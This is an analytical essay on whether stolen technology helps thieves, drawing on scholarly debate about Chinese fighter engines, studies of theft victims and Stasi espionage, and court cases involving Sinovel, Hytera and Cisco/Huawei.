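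Suppose a factory tries to copy a stolen jet engine design. Its blades look right, but the engine fails on the test stand. If the cause lies somewhere in 20 production settings, each with three plausible values, there are about 3.5 billion combinations, and each test is slow and expensive. Engineers who have seen similar failures can rule out most of them. The original maker has such engineers because it developed earlier engines. The F-22's engine, the F119, for example, descends from American fighter engines of the 1970s. A thief's engineers have to gain much of that experience through their own failures.

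China had access to Rolls-Royce turbofans in the 1970s and later bought other foreign engines to study. From 2010 to 2015, it spent about $22 billion developing an engine for its combat aircraft. When it tried to build its own version of the Su-27, the Chinese engines at one point reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flight hours, compared with every 400 for the Russian aircraft. An engine intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later, according to an anonymous source, engineers still had not found the main cause. These reports go up to early 2019, and Chinese engines have improved since.

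Stolen information can still help an engine maker. Gilli and Gilli wrote in The Washington Post that theft helps most when the thief is "almost there" and has one or a few hurdles left. Engineers on the F-117 estimated that the last 10 per cent of the work accounted for 40 per cent of the cost. If a company has solved everything except how to cast one alloy, a document describing the casting could save it years.

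### Farley's objections

In *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property* (The Diplomat, 2019), Professor Robert Farley welcomed the argument that advanced weapons are hard to copy and thought that, if correct, it had enormous implications for the balance of power in Asia. In a second column for The Diplomat, he questioned whether the Dreadnought and stealth were comparable cases. He argued that the Dreadnought was an "architectural" innovation, a new arrangement of mostly existing technologies, whereas stealth came from cutting-edge research. Japan and the United States had thought of the all-big-gun battleship before Britain but built theirs more slowly. He suggested that precision-guided weapons were a better modern parallel to the Dreadnought, and China seemed to have mastered those more effectively than stealth.

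In the first part of The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, Gilli and Gilli replied that their theory explains why copying has become harder over 150 years and does not try to rank innovations within one period. They also doubted that the Dreadnought was an architectural innovation, since it used components that were new or still in development, and the Royal Navy did not settle on a system for aiming at long range until 1913. The F-22, they argued, could count as architectural because it combined improved versions of the F-117's stealth and of older fighters' engines and sensors.

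The reply shows that the distinction between the two kinds of innovation is loose, but it doesn't fully answer Farley's objection. A new combination of technologies is easy to copy for a country that already has those technologies. Germany could make, or quickly learn to make, most of what went into a Dreadnought. The F-22 combined technologies that American companies had spent decades developing, and China lacked several of the main ones.

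Farley's other objection was that many industrialised countries can build simpler weapons, such as cruise and ballistic missiles, and that whether they do depends more on choice than on ability. He put chemical and even nuclear weapons in the same group. His separate blog post, *Acquisitions…*, described China's main achievements as architectural and pointed to its formidable missile arsenal. In a statement for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, James Lewis had similarly judged Chinese applied research not yet sufficient for building modern weapons "except in a few areas, such as missiles".

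Gady put a related point to Mauro Gilli: an anti-ship missile costs around a million dollars at most, while the aircraft carrier it threatens costs over $13 billion. Gilli called the objection valid, but answered that the United States can also force its rivals into expensive defences, and that China would hardly be building carriers, fighters and submarines if it thought missiles were enough. His answer addresses the military value of missiles, not how easy they are to copy. The theory suggests they should be easier to copy than fighters, since a missile has fewer parts and has to work only once. Missiles therefore limit which weapons the theory covers more than they contradict it. That limit matters because a military can gain a great deal from weapons that are not the most advanced. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) credits the absorption of foreign technology with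 most of the Chinese military's current capabilities, but also notes that the advanced kinds are difficult to copy.

Farley added that the article barely discussed export controls or the arms trade. If controls kept China from buying the right machine tools and materials, some of its difficulty came from American policy rather than complexity.

### Whether a copy has to be as good

Gilli and Gilli measure China's success against the F-22, the best aircraft of its kind. The debate over their article, which included an exchange with Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh (*Correspondence*, 2019), also covered whether a copier needs to match the leader. Farley observed that China might trail the United States in stealth but was ahead of everyone else. In *China's Military, Take 3* (1999), Gill and O'Hanlon had agreed with their critics that a war over Taiwan would be extremely serious whatever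 the conventional military balance.

In the second part of *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, Gilli and Gilli argued that a second-best stealth aircraft may be worth little. A small defect can make it visible to radar, and radars keep improving, so an aircraft that is nearly good enough may soon be useless. They accepted that tactics and electronic warfare can make up for some of the deficiency, as Serbia's tactics did in 1999. But China had not designed the J-20 to compensate for its weaknesses. The aircraft lacked both a cannon and the engine power for close combat, where being visible at long range would matter less.

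This is a good argument about a duel between a J-20 and an F-22, but it is less persuasive for other uses. Most of the aircraft a J-20 might meet are not F-22s, and an air force with enough adequate fighters can threaten tankers, ships and bases. How good a copy must be depends on what its owner wants to do with it. Even a perfect copy would not bring equal results without the skill to use it. Major Derek Ecklebe of the US Air Force makes this point in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), calling stealth technology "only part of the equation".

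### What makes an object hard to copy

Gilli and Gilli count software among the hardest parts of a fighter. They describe the difficulty of writing it and making it work with the aircraft. A thief who steals the F-22's code gets an exact copy of all 1.7 million lines, while no factory can copy a turbine blade so faithfully. The code still would not fly a J-20, because its programmers wrote it for an aircraft with a different airframe, engines and sensors.

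Complexity therefore protects an object only under certain conditions. A fighter engine meets all of those below, and a missile meets fewer. An object is hard to copy to the extent that:

1. The thief has to make it again, and can introduce errors that the original did not have.
2. Its parts affect one another in ways that nobody can predict from the drawings.
3. Small errors cause large losses of performance.
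4. Faults appear only in testing, and a failed test does not identify the cause.
5. Its makers' knowledge is largely unwritten and spread over many people and companies.
6. Making it takes specialised equipment that the thief does not have and cannot readily buy.
7. It works only in combination with other things that the thief also lacks.
8. It is of little use unless it is nearly as good as the best, and the best keeps improving.

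## How the sceptical view has held up since 2015

The sceptical view combines three claims: that theft does little harm to its victims, that China cannot absorb the most advanced technology, and that the American lead will therefore last. One of these can be false even if the others are true. Theft can badly hurt a company even when the thief gains almost nothing, and a country can lose its lead to a rival that steals nothing. Lindsay accepted that some companies could suffer badly, so the claim about harm reflects general scepticism more than his argument.

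### What victims lose

*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, draft of March 2026) compiles 164 publicly disclosed attempts to steal business secrets from companies in the United States. China was the beneficiary in 129. The thieves delivered the secrets in 126 cases and failed in 38. Most of the secrets were technical, but some were commercial. For example, a manager at a Chinese plant of Orbit Irrigation, an American sprinkler maker, gave the company's pricing strategy to a local competitor, which used it to undercut Orbit.

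Kao and Tadepalli used an event study, a method that follows companies from before an event to some years after it and compares them with companies that the event did not touch. In simplified form, their equation is:

log(revenue) = firm effect + industry-year effect + γₖ + error

The firm effect allows for the fact that some companies are always larger than others. The industry-year effect removes whatever happened to the whole industry in a given year, such as a recession. What remains, γₖ, is the difference between victims and comparable companies k years after the theft began. (This γ has nothing to do with absorptive capacity.)

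Five years after the theft began, victims' revenue was about 40 per cent lower than the comparison implied. Their R&D spending fell by a similar amount, though more slowly, and that estimate is less certain. These falls are relative to the rest of the industry. If a victim's revenue slips from $100 million to $90 million while similar companies grow from $100 million to $150 million, the victim is 40 per cent below where it would have been, although its sales have dropped by only 10 per cent.

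Thieves may choose companies that are already heading for trouble, so Kao and Tadepalli ran the same analysis on failed attempts. In one, a technical director at the paint company Valspar downloaded its secrets before leaving for a competitor in Shanghai, but police arrested him before he could hand them over. Companies targeted in failed thefts had no detectable fall in revenue or R&D. The difference between successful and failed thefts was statistically significant for revenue but not for R&D.

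The comparison is a good one, but it has two weaknesses. First, as Kao and Tadepalli acknowledge, a badly run company may both fail to stop thieves and decline for other reasons. They found no significant differences between the two groups before the thefts, although the group of failed attempts is small. Second, a company whose sales collapse has a reason to look for a thief, while one that keeps growing may never notice a theft. Failed attempts usually come to light because somebody caught the thief in the act, regardless of sales. The known successful thefts may therefore include too many declining companies, and comparing them with failed attempts would not correct for that.

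Even so, it is hard to argue that theft does little harm in the serious cases that become public. The revenue losses came entirely from cases in which the victim claimed above-median damages, so the 40 per cent figure should not be applied to every theft. Losses were also greatest in industries that spend relatively little on R&D. Kao and Tadepalli favour the explanation that technology in fast-moving industries soon becomes obsolete anyway, so its owner has less to lose. They add that slow-moving industries may be worse at innovating to recover from a theft.

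### Whether China gained what the victims lost

Few of the thefts can be traced to a company that profited. Only 27 cases involved a suspect company with publicly traded shares, and many of the thieves meant to found a start-up or supply a small firm. Kao and Tadepalli therefore looked for China's gains in trade statistics, using only the cases with a Chinese beneficiary.

Ten years after a successful theft, American exports in the affected product categories were about 40 per cent lower, and world exports about 10 per cent lower. Chinese exports fell at first and later recovered, and China did not measurably increase its share of the market. These figures are not evidence that Chinese exporters took over the sales Americans lost, if that is what General Alexander meant by a "transfer of wealth".

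The test with failed attempts worked less well here. Chinese exports rose even in sectors where the theft had failed, which suggests that they were growing for other reasons. Kao and Tadepalli conclude that, given this growth, successful theft probably did even less for them than the raw figures suggest. But about a third of the product categories with failed thefts also had successful ones, so the two groups overlap.

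A larger problem is that export figures leave out any sales Chinese companies gained at home, as Kao and Tadepalli point out. Suppose an American company sells $100 million of machines a year to China, and a Chinese company steals the design and takes over those customers. American exports fall by $100 million and Chinese exports don't change, so world exports fall by the same amount. China has gained an industry, but the trade figures show only America's loss. This can't be the whole explanation, because the victims' domestic sales fell as well as their exports to China. Still, the lack of a gain in export share is weak evidence that the thieves failed to absorb what they took.

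The study therefore supports Brenner's complaint that Lindsay had underrated the damage to companies, and it leaves Lindsay's doubts about China's gains largely untested.

### What East Germany gained

The best measurement of a thief's gains comes from East Germany. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the records of the Stasi, the country's Ministry for State Security, to study what its informants in the West sent home between 1970 and 1989. They estimated that without this espionage the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if East German productivity was 40 per cent of the Western level, it would have been about 35 per cent without the stolen information.

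In their working paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) assigned a database of 189,725 items to 16 industries, using keywords that Stasi evaluators had given the items when they arrived. They tested whether East Germany narrowed the gap in total factor productivity (the output an industry achieves beyond what its labour and capital explain) by more in industries that had recently received more stolen information. They allowed for the size of the initial gap and for each country's own research, which they measured by patent applications.

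More information might have gone to industries that were about to improve anyway. To reduce this problem, Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only informants who were already active at the start of the period, then again using the sudden loss of informants, and found somewhat larger effects both times. They also found no effect of the espionage on the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, as one would expect if the information went only to East Germany.

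The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The working paper put the average productivity gap in 1989 at 189 per cent and estimated that it would have been only 6.3 percentage points wider without espionage, a smaller effect than in the published article. The estimated effect was much larger in electronics, the Stasi's main target, where the gap was 416 per cent and would have been 562 per cent without espionage.

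East Germany avoided some of the waste that Lindsay described. State companies sent the Stasi lists of the technology they wanted, and the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena had a Stasi branch office on its premises. In November 1986 its head applied for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered manufacturing information and a chip in the first half of 1988, and the technology for making it that September. The request was marked "partly realized" in the records. Even with this level of organisation and a precise request, delivery took nearly two years, which is a long time in the chip industry.

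A few high-quality items produced most of the gains. This fits Lindsay's view that a thief wastes most of what it collects, but it also shows why theft can still be profitable.

The gains were also larger in industries that were already closer to the West German level, as the theory of absorptive capacity would predict. This East German result concerns how far the thief is behind the victim, whereas Lindsay claimed that absorption is hardest for the most sophisticated products. A thief whose own industry is nearly as good as the victim's may be able to absorb even a very sophisticated product.

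Theft also had a drawback that Lindsay and Cheung had expected. Glitz and Meyersson found that it tended to displace East Germany's own research, as measured by patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis had gone further and judged the Stasi's scientific espionage a failure, because its secrecy conflicted with the openness that science needs. The productivity figures suggest that the theft was a net benefit to East Germany, at least over the two decades in the data.

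Compared with East Germany, modern China has both advantages and disadvantages in using stolen technology. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) notes that East Germans shared a language and social ties with their targets, and that their economy resembled West Germany's more than the Soviet economy resembled America's. But China's economy is far larger and more open, so it has more companies able to use a stolen idea and more customers for the resulting products.

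### Aircraft, memory chips and lithography

Cheung and colleagues use Chinese planners' own stages, from introduction to re-innovation, to describe how China's defence industry assimilates foreign technology. In the last stage, engineers combine foreign and domestic technology to improve on what they started with. Cheung and colleagues rank the possible results in eight categories, from duplicative imitation to radical innovation. They also distinguish absorptive capacity from innovative capacity, which is the ability to do original research that leads to new products. A country can therefore become very good at improving foreign designs before it can replace them with its own.

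They say foreign technology and the industry's growing ability to absorb it contributed most to the revival of Chinese defence production. But the three cases they study in detail all began with lawful access: the British Spey jet engine, the Russian Su-27 fighter, and Chinese work on parts for the Boeing 787. China bought a licence for the Spey in 1975. Even with the manufacturer's help, which a thief would not have, it took until the early 2000s to certify a version made wholly in China.

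Fighter aircraft are still the sceptics' best example, though a weaker one than in 2015. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring with hackers in China to steal data on American military aircraft, including the F-22 and F-35. The hackers took files, but there is no public sign that the aircraft's designers went to China to explain the designs. China has since put the J-20 into large-scale production and, at a parade in September 2025, displayed a second stealth fighter, the J-35A. Chinese engines have replaced Russian ones in newer J-20s. China began developing a more powerful engine, the WS-15, in the 1990s, and a J-20 reportedly first flew with two of them in 2023. Short life between overhauls was one of the main weaknesses of earlier Chinese engines, and outsiders still lack reliable figures for the newer ones.

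China can evidently build stealth fighters in quantity, so it would now be wrong to say flatly that it could not absorb such technology. How much the stolen files contributed is unknown. They may have helped with the airframe by showing which shapes and materials the Americans had chosen. The engine took about 30 years, as one would expect from Gilli and Gilli's account of unwritten manufacturing knowledge.

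Memory chips are a harder case for the sceptics. Making DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, takes hundreds of steps, each with its own settings. In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged ten people over the transfer of Samsung's DRAM process to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese company founded in 2016. According to the prosecutors, a departing Samsung employee copied details of some 600 steps by hand. CXMT hired former Samsung staff, who tested and adjusted the process on its equipment, and by 2023 it was mass-producing chips of the generation the process was designed for. A Seoul court had sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison in February 2025 for his part in leaking DRAM technology to CXMT.

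If the prosecutors are right, CXMT used stolen technology to master one of the world's most demanding manufacturing processes in about seven years. The handwritten notes gave it the kind of settings that someone copying a jet engine from drawings has to find through failed tests. The former employees had the judgement to adapt those settings to different machines. CXMT could also buy most of the machines from the foreign suppliers that equipped its competitors.

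Access to manufacturing equipment mattered as much as knowledge. American prosecutors accused another Chinese company, Fujian Jinhua, of obtaining DRAM secrets from the American manufacturer Micron through Jinhua's Taiwanese partner UMC, which had hired Micron engineers. In 2018 the United States restricted exports to Jinhua, and American equipment suppliers withdrew. Jinhua's plans for mass production stalled because, whatever it had learned, it could not make chips in volume without the equipment. UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020, but an American judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024.

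CXMT has narrowed its gap with the leaders but not closed it. In late 2025 it presented DDR5 memory, the current standard, but Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were ahead in the most advanced processes and in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside AI accelerators. These three also use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which CXMT cannot buy.

EUV lithography machines print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Netherlands has never allowed it to ship one to China. The machine produces its light by firing a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors polished almost to the smoothness of single atoms, which the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. ASML disclosed in 2023 that a former employee in China had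 taken data about its technology, but did not say that the data concerned EUV.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype EUV machine early in 2025. It filled most of a factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. Precise optics of the kind Zeiss makes were among the main things still missing. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took almost two decades to go from a prototype to commercial production.

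The lithography project had people who had worked on the original, which the fighter programme apparently did not. They seem to have saved years, since many specialists had expected China to take much longer to reach a prototype. But they could not bring the suppliers with them. CXMT could buy its equipment because toolmakers ordinarily sell to chipmakers, but a company copying the most advanced tool needs parts that nobody will sell it, so it has to make them or find someone else who can.

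Sophistication, which Lindsay's 2015 brief emphasised, does not by itself explain these three cases, because DRAM production is also extremely sophisticated. China put stolen technology to use soonest where it had the recipe, the people and the equipment, and its use is still incomplete where it lacked one or more of them. Three cases can't establish how much each of these matters, particularly since China also worked hard on all three technologies by lawful means.

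### China was also doing its own research

China's R&D spending rose from about 1.4 trillion yuan in 2015, according to its National Bureau of Statistics, to about 3.6 trillion in 2024. Over the same period its companies bought foreign equipment and licences, worked with foreign partners and hired experienced staff. Any of these could have produced a better chip or aircraft without theft.

Hiring is especially hard to separate from espionage. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) describes a Chinese campaign of cyber intrusions, insider theft and technology transfer disguised as collaboration, but accepts that the movement of talent is legitimate and even benefits innovation. An engineer who moves from Samsung to CXMT may lawfully take twenty years of experience with her, but not a list of process settings. Both would help her new employer, and an outsider who sees only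 the finished chip can't tell how much came from each. Kao and Tadepalli report that more than 7,000 people had taken part in China's Thousand Talents recruitment programme by 2018, and they describe most forms of research collaboration as legitimate.

CXMT also had lawful sources of technology. It licensed and bought patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and it had generous support from the Chinese state. The South Korean cases may show that stolen settings went into its process, but they can't show how long CXMT would have taken without them.

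Cohen and Levinthal's formula, z = M + γ(θΣM_others + T), shows why it is difficult to tell how much a theft contributed to a country's progress. Suppose a country starts with M = 10 units of its own research, an absorptive capacity of γ = 0.2 and 50 units of lawfully available outside knowledge. It adds 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 20 units to its knowledge. Some years later its own research has grown to 40 and γ to 0.6, and it also steals 20 units. It now adds 40 + 0.6 × (50 + 20) = 82. The theft contributed only 0.6 × 20 = 12 of the 62-unit increase, though someone who knew about it might credit it with all 62.

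Yet the same theft would have contributed only 0.2 × 20 = 4 units at the start. China's research spending therefore weakens the inference that theft caused its progress, but also gives a reason to think that each theft is now worth more. A sceptic who cites the growth of Chinese research to dismiss the importance of theft must also accept that China absorbs stolen material better than it did in 2015.

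Researchers can partly get around the problem in a few ways. One is to study East Germany, where a Western embargo had closed most lawful channels, so the effects of espionage are easier to isolate. Another is to compare failed and successful thefts, which helps because Chinese research was growing in both groups of industries. By making this comparison, Kao and Tadepalli could see that Chinese exports were rising where thieves had obtained nothing. Criminal cases sometimes make it possible to trace a particular document to a particular factory, but prosecutors choose cases they can prove, and these may not be typical.

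Slow progress is also hard to interpret. Farley thought the debate over fighter aircraft had neglected export controls, and these may explain China's lack of EUV machines just as well as the difficulty of absorbing the knowledge does. The two explanations imply different outcomes if the controls ended, but nobody has been able to test this so far.

### Whether the American lead lasted

The American lead has lasted in some fields but not others. American companies still make the best fighter engines, but Chinese companies dominate the manufacture of solar panels and batteries. In two of the three technologies above, the leader was not American to begin with. South Korean companies have led in memory chips, with Micron as the main American competitor. The lithography machines are Dutch, although they contain important American parts.

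Theft can save a country years of work and still leave it behind if the leader moves faster, so a lasting lead does not show that the theft was useless. The Soviet Union stole Western technology on an enormous scale. Cheung and colleagues quote the CIA's 1985 judgement that virtually every Soviet military research project, more than 5,000 a year by the early 1980s, benefited from Western documents and hardware. Yet they also describe the Soviet defence industry as falling increasingly behind in the country's final decades. East Germany likewise gained from espionage but remained far less productive than West Germany.

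The sceptics' argument for a lasting lead also assumes that the leader keeps advancing at the same pace. If the estimated fall in victims' R&D is right, theft can narrow the lead even when the thief absorbs nothing, because a company that loses revenue has less to spend on its next product. Kao and Tadepalli found the fall only in less concentrated industries, perhaps because dominant companies still earned enough to pay for their research. They found no sign that competitors in the same industry gained or lost much, so other American companies did not obviously make up the difference.

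### Lindsay's later work

Lindsay has since moved from studying the use of stolen data to studying the conditions under which spies succeed. *Age of Deception* (Lindsay, 2025) treats cyber espionage as "secret statecraft", the use of organised deception for strategic advantage. In his theory, intelligence performance depends on how vulnerable the target's institutions are and how well the attacker's organisation works in secret. He gives less weight to sophisticated technology than to the political setting. The theory is mainly about what he and Cheung called acquisition in 2015, but it shares their emphasis on organisations over tools.

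Lindsay also expects the patterns of deception to persist despite AI, because technology did not create them. Jason Healey, a cyber policy scholar at Columbia University, is less sure. In his review of the book, *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests* (2026), he objects that new technology need not help attackers and defenders equally, and that AI is already making software vulnerabilities easier to find. He adds that Lindsay dwells on the difficulties attackers face and rarely gives defenders' difficulties as much attention. Brenner made a similar complaint a decade earlier about Lindsay's view of Chinese espionage.

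The book includes a chapter on Chinese cyber power. Healey would have preferred a narrower study of Chinese intellectual property theft, which could have traced how particular stolen secrets were absorbed and applied.

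## Stolen source code that worked in the thief's products

Court records allow that kind of tracing for a few thefts of source code, the text that programmers write and can read. A program called a compiler translates source code into machine code, which a chip can run but people find very hard to read. Someone who steals only the machine code can run the program but will struggle to change it. An engineer who has the source code and understands enough of it can alter the program and compile it again.

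### Sinovel's turbines

The Chinese company Sinovel was unusually well placed to use what it stole, because the victim, American Superconductor (AMSC), had helped to develop its products. AMSC, a Massachusetts company, sold the electronics and software that control wind turbines. Its general counsel testified that Sinovel accounted for about 75 per cent of AMSC's business (Powell, 2013, *Testimony of John W. Powell*). AMSC had worked with Sinovel from its earliest days to expand production and design new turbines.

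Sinovel wanted an update because new Chinese rules required turbines to keep running through a brief drop in the grid's voltage, an ability called low-voltage ride-through. Greentech Media's *AMSC Employee Pleads Guilty to Passing Code to Sinovel* reports that an upgraded version of AMSC's code let Sinovel add this ability to its 1.5-megawatt turbine.

On 7 March 2011 Dejan Karabasevic, head of automation engineering at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, secretly downloaded source code from an AMSC computer in Wisconsin. On 31 March Sinovel refused deliveries from AMSC worth about $70 million. On 2 June, 87 days after the download, a Sinovel manager at a wind farm in Gansu told Karabasevic that the software update had passed a voltage test on 21 turbines, according to the charges quoted in Green Building Advisor's *A Chinese Firm Is Convicted of Stealing Trade Secrets*. According to the same charges,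 Sinovel copied the software into a turbine in Charlestown, Massachusetts, on 25 October.

CleanTechies' *Wind Turbine Case Not So Civil* reports that prosecutors alleged Karabasevic adapted the code himself. PI Magazine Asia's *Sinovel Indicted for Stealing Trade Secrets* describes messages in which he told his contacts at Sinovel that he had sent the "full code", and that Sinovel could "separate from AMSC" if they managed to adapt it. Sinovel had allegedly offered him about $1.7 million for six years' work, so it was buying his skill as well as the files.

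In January 2018 a jury in Wisconsin convicted Sinovel of conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and wire fraud. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*, the trial evidence showed the download on 7 March and the use of the compiled code in Massachusetts. The Gansu test is less certain, because a guilty verdict doesn't confirm every dated detail in the charges. The claim that Sinovel put the code into thousands of turbines comes from Powell, whose company was suing Sinovel at the time. Shepard's *China's Sinovel Indicted in the United States for Stealing AMSC Trade Secrets* (2013) reports that prosecutors alleged Sinovel had used the code in four turbines in the United States, all in Massachusetts.

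The court found that AMSC had lost more than $550 million. It fined Sinovel the maximum of $1.5 million, and Sinovel agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million in a settlement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group for Theft of Trade Secrets*.

The code itself was worth much less than that. Powell estimated that reproducing it would have cost several tens of millions of dollars. AMSC lost so much more because the theft allowed its largest customer to leave. Prosecutors often mentioned the $800 million that Sinovel owed or had promised AMSC, but that sum also covered equipment and services that a copy of the code could not replace. AMSC might have lost some of the orders anyway. Greentech Media describes a shrinking Chinese wind market that spring and says Sinovel needed to cut its costs.

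### Hytera's radios

Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, stole code from Motorola for a product it had been unable to develop. The product was a radio that used digital mobile radio (DMR), a technology whose shared software protocols let radios of different brands communicate. Motorola had spent years and tens of millions of dollars developing its DMR radios. Hytera could use the same protocols, but after three years it had no working prototype.

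*Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd*, a federal appeals court opinion by Judge Hamilton (2024), describes how Hytera obtained Motorola's documents and source code. In June 2007 Hytera's chief executive approached G.S. Kok, a Motorola engineer in Malaysia, and recruited him with shares later worth about $2.5 million. Two of Kok's colleagues followed. One of them, Y.T. Kok, was secretly on Hytera's payroll while still working for Motorola. In June 2008 he downloaded more than a hundred documents in response to Hytera's questions about specific problems with its radios. The two colleagues took more than 10,000 documents in all, as well as source code.

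Between 2010 and 2014, Hytera launched a line of radios that witnesses at trial called "functionally indistinguishable" from Motorola's. Hytera's engineers had inserted parts of the stolen code directly into the radios, and small programming errors appeared in exactly the same places as in the original. The first of these radios went on sale about two years after the June 2008 downloads.

On appeal, Hytera admitted the theft and the copying and disputed only the damages, so the main facts are well established. The trial judge, Charles Norgle, found that none of Hytera's DMR radios would work without Motorola's code. He rejected as not credible the claim by Hytera's experts that the company could have released its radios within six months without the stolen material. He put Hytera's savings on research and development at $73.6 million and its revenue from the radios at $734.1 million.

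Not all of that revenue came from what Hytera stole. A stolen component can be indispensable to a product without accounting for all of the profit. Hytera argued that customers also valued its dealer network, its willingness to customise products, and features such as the first colour screen on a DMR radio. The appeals court did not endorse these claims, but it told the lower court to consider them when recalculating the copyright damages.

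In 2020 a jury awarded Motorola $764.6 million, which Norgle later reduced to $543.7 million. In July 2024 the appeals court upheld $407.4 million of that for trade secret theft. It sent the remaining $136.3 million, awarded for copyright infringement, back to the trial court to be greatly reduced, mainly because Motorola had not shown that the thieves downloaded the code from a server in the United States. Hytera also pleaded guilty to a criminal charge in 2025. The judge in that case fined it $50 million and found that Motorola had lost $214 million in profits, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Telecommunications Company Fined $50 Million for Conspiring To Steal Technology* (2026).

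### Cisco's router code

The evidence is weaker in the dispute between Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, and its Chinese competitor Huawei. In January 2003 Cisco sued Huawei, alleging that Huawei had copied parts of IOS, the operating system of Cisco's routers, into the software of its Quidway routers and switches. Cisco said that the Quidway software contained text strings, file names and bugs identical to those in IOS.

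Cisco alleged that Huawei had copied up to 1.5 million lines of its code. In March 2003 Huawei conceded in court papers that it had used some Cisco code, but said the copying was accidental and much smaller, according to Silicon Republic's *3Com JV partner admits copying Cisco code* (2003). IEEE Spectrum's *Huawei/Cisco Tests China's Respect for Property Rights* reports that Huawei admitted an employee had copied 2 per cent of the router operating software from Cisco.

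A neutral expert examined Cisco's and Huawei's code, and Cisco later published extracts from the report. The expert concluded that Huawei had used Cisco's source code, citing matching comments and spacing and a nearly identical routine called strcmp. The matching spacing is good evidence of copying, because programmers who work independently don't space a whole file the same way. Strcmp is a standard name for a routine that compares two pieces of text. Any competent programmer could write one, so the copied routine is poor evidence of how much Huawei gained.

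The companies put the lawsuit on hold after agreeing on a process for reviewing changes to Huawei's products, according to Converge Digest's *Cisco and Huawei Stay Litigation*. The case never went to trial, so no jury decided when Huawei obtained the code, how soon it used the code, or what the copying was worth. Huawei already made routers and had its own operating system for them. If Huawei's 2 per cent figure is roughly right, the copying probably saved its programmers some work, whereas Hytera got a product it had failed to make.

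### What made quick use possible

Sinovel apparently had the stolen code running in less than three months, while Hytera took about two years to bring a radio to market. Three conditions explain most of the difference.

The first is that the code works in the form it was stolen. Both companies could compile it and benefit from decisions that the original programmers had made over many years. A thief has to understand little of the code to do this, as the errors in Hytera's version show. Engineers who had worked out what each part did and rewritten it themselves would have been very unlikely to make the same small mistakes in the same places.

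The thief also needs the hardware that the code was written for, so stolen F-22 software would not fly a J-20. Sinovel already had suitable turbines standing in Chinese wind farms, since AMSC had written the code for turbines like Sinovel's. Hytera still had to finish designing a radio, then test and manufacture it. The stolen trade secrets helped with this too, because they included some of Motorola's hardware designs and testing procedures.

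The last condition is that someone can adapt the code. Sinovel relied on an engineer from AMSC and Hytera on three from Motorola, so both companies obtained some of the victim's tacit knowledge along with its files. Neither case shows what a hacker could have done with the files alone. The engineers may have mattered less for Sinovel, which needed a limited change to a working product, than for Hytera, which had been stuck for years.

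These cases can't show how often stolen code proves useful. Powell pointed out that a competitor's use of stolen source code is hard to prove, but that investigators can extract the compiled version from a device and compare it with the original. A thief who can't get the code working never sells such a device, so the theft may never come to light. The cases that reach court therefore overrepresent successes. They still refute any claim that stolen technology of this sort always takes years to absorb.

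### Whether the thief could improve the code

A thief who could run stolen code but not change it would soon have an outdated product. The Sinovel case offers little evidence about whether Sinovel could modify the code. Austrian police arrested Karabasevic on 1 July 2011, almost four months before prosecutors say the software was installed in Charlestown, so Sinovel could evidently install it without him. But Sinovel may only have been copying a version he had already modified, and the six-year contract suggests that it had expected to need him for longer.

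Hytera's later products provide much better evidence. In a dispute over whether Hytera still owed Motorola royalties, Judge Pacold (2025), in *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, examined how Hytera's code had developed since the theft. Most of the older radios ran on a chip called the C55. Hytera had developed a set of code called Gen 2 for a newer chip, the C67, which supported a more advanced DMR mode that the C55 did not. One of Motorola's experts accepted that Gen 2 was "light years away from" the original C55 code.

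Hytera kept the stolen code working for a decade, moved it to new hardware and added features. According to another of Motorola's experts, it also used some of the research money it had saved to develop features that would set its radios apart. East German industry had tended to do less of its own research when it received stolen information. Hytera seems to have redirected its research instead, although the evidence for this comes from Motorola's witness.

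Replacing the stolen code was harder. After losing at trial in 2020, Hytera assigned about 100 engineers to a redesign that took 18 months. The team began with Gen 2 and tried to remove what belonged to Motorola. It could have started from Hytera's own early prototype of 2007, but one of the two experts leading the redesign considered that technology too old.

Hytera called this a "clean room" process. In a true clean room, one group describes what a program has to do and a separate group, which has never seen the original, writes new code from the description. At Hytera, only one of the teams worked in isolation. Engineers who had worked with the stolen material wrote many of the descriptions and edited much of the remaining code.

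Gen 2 had about 1.3 million lines. Hytera removed more than 500,000 and added more than 300,000, so up to 800,000 of the old lines, about 60 per cent, remained. Line counts are a rough guide, because Hytera had written some of the surviving code itself, and some of the deleted lines were only notes on past revisions. Pacold looked at what the code did and how it was organised, and found that many of the changes just renamed a part or replaced it with another that did the same job. The new H-Series radios, launched in October 2021, were "substantially the same product", and she ordered Hytera to pay $59.3 million in unpaid royalties, plus interest.

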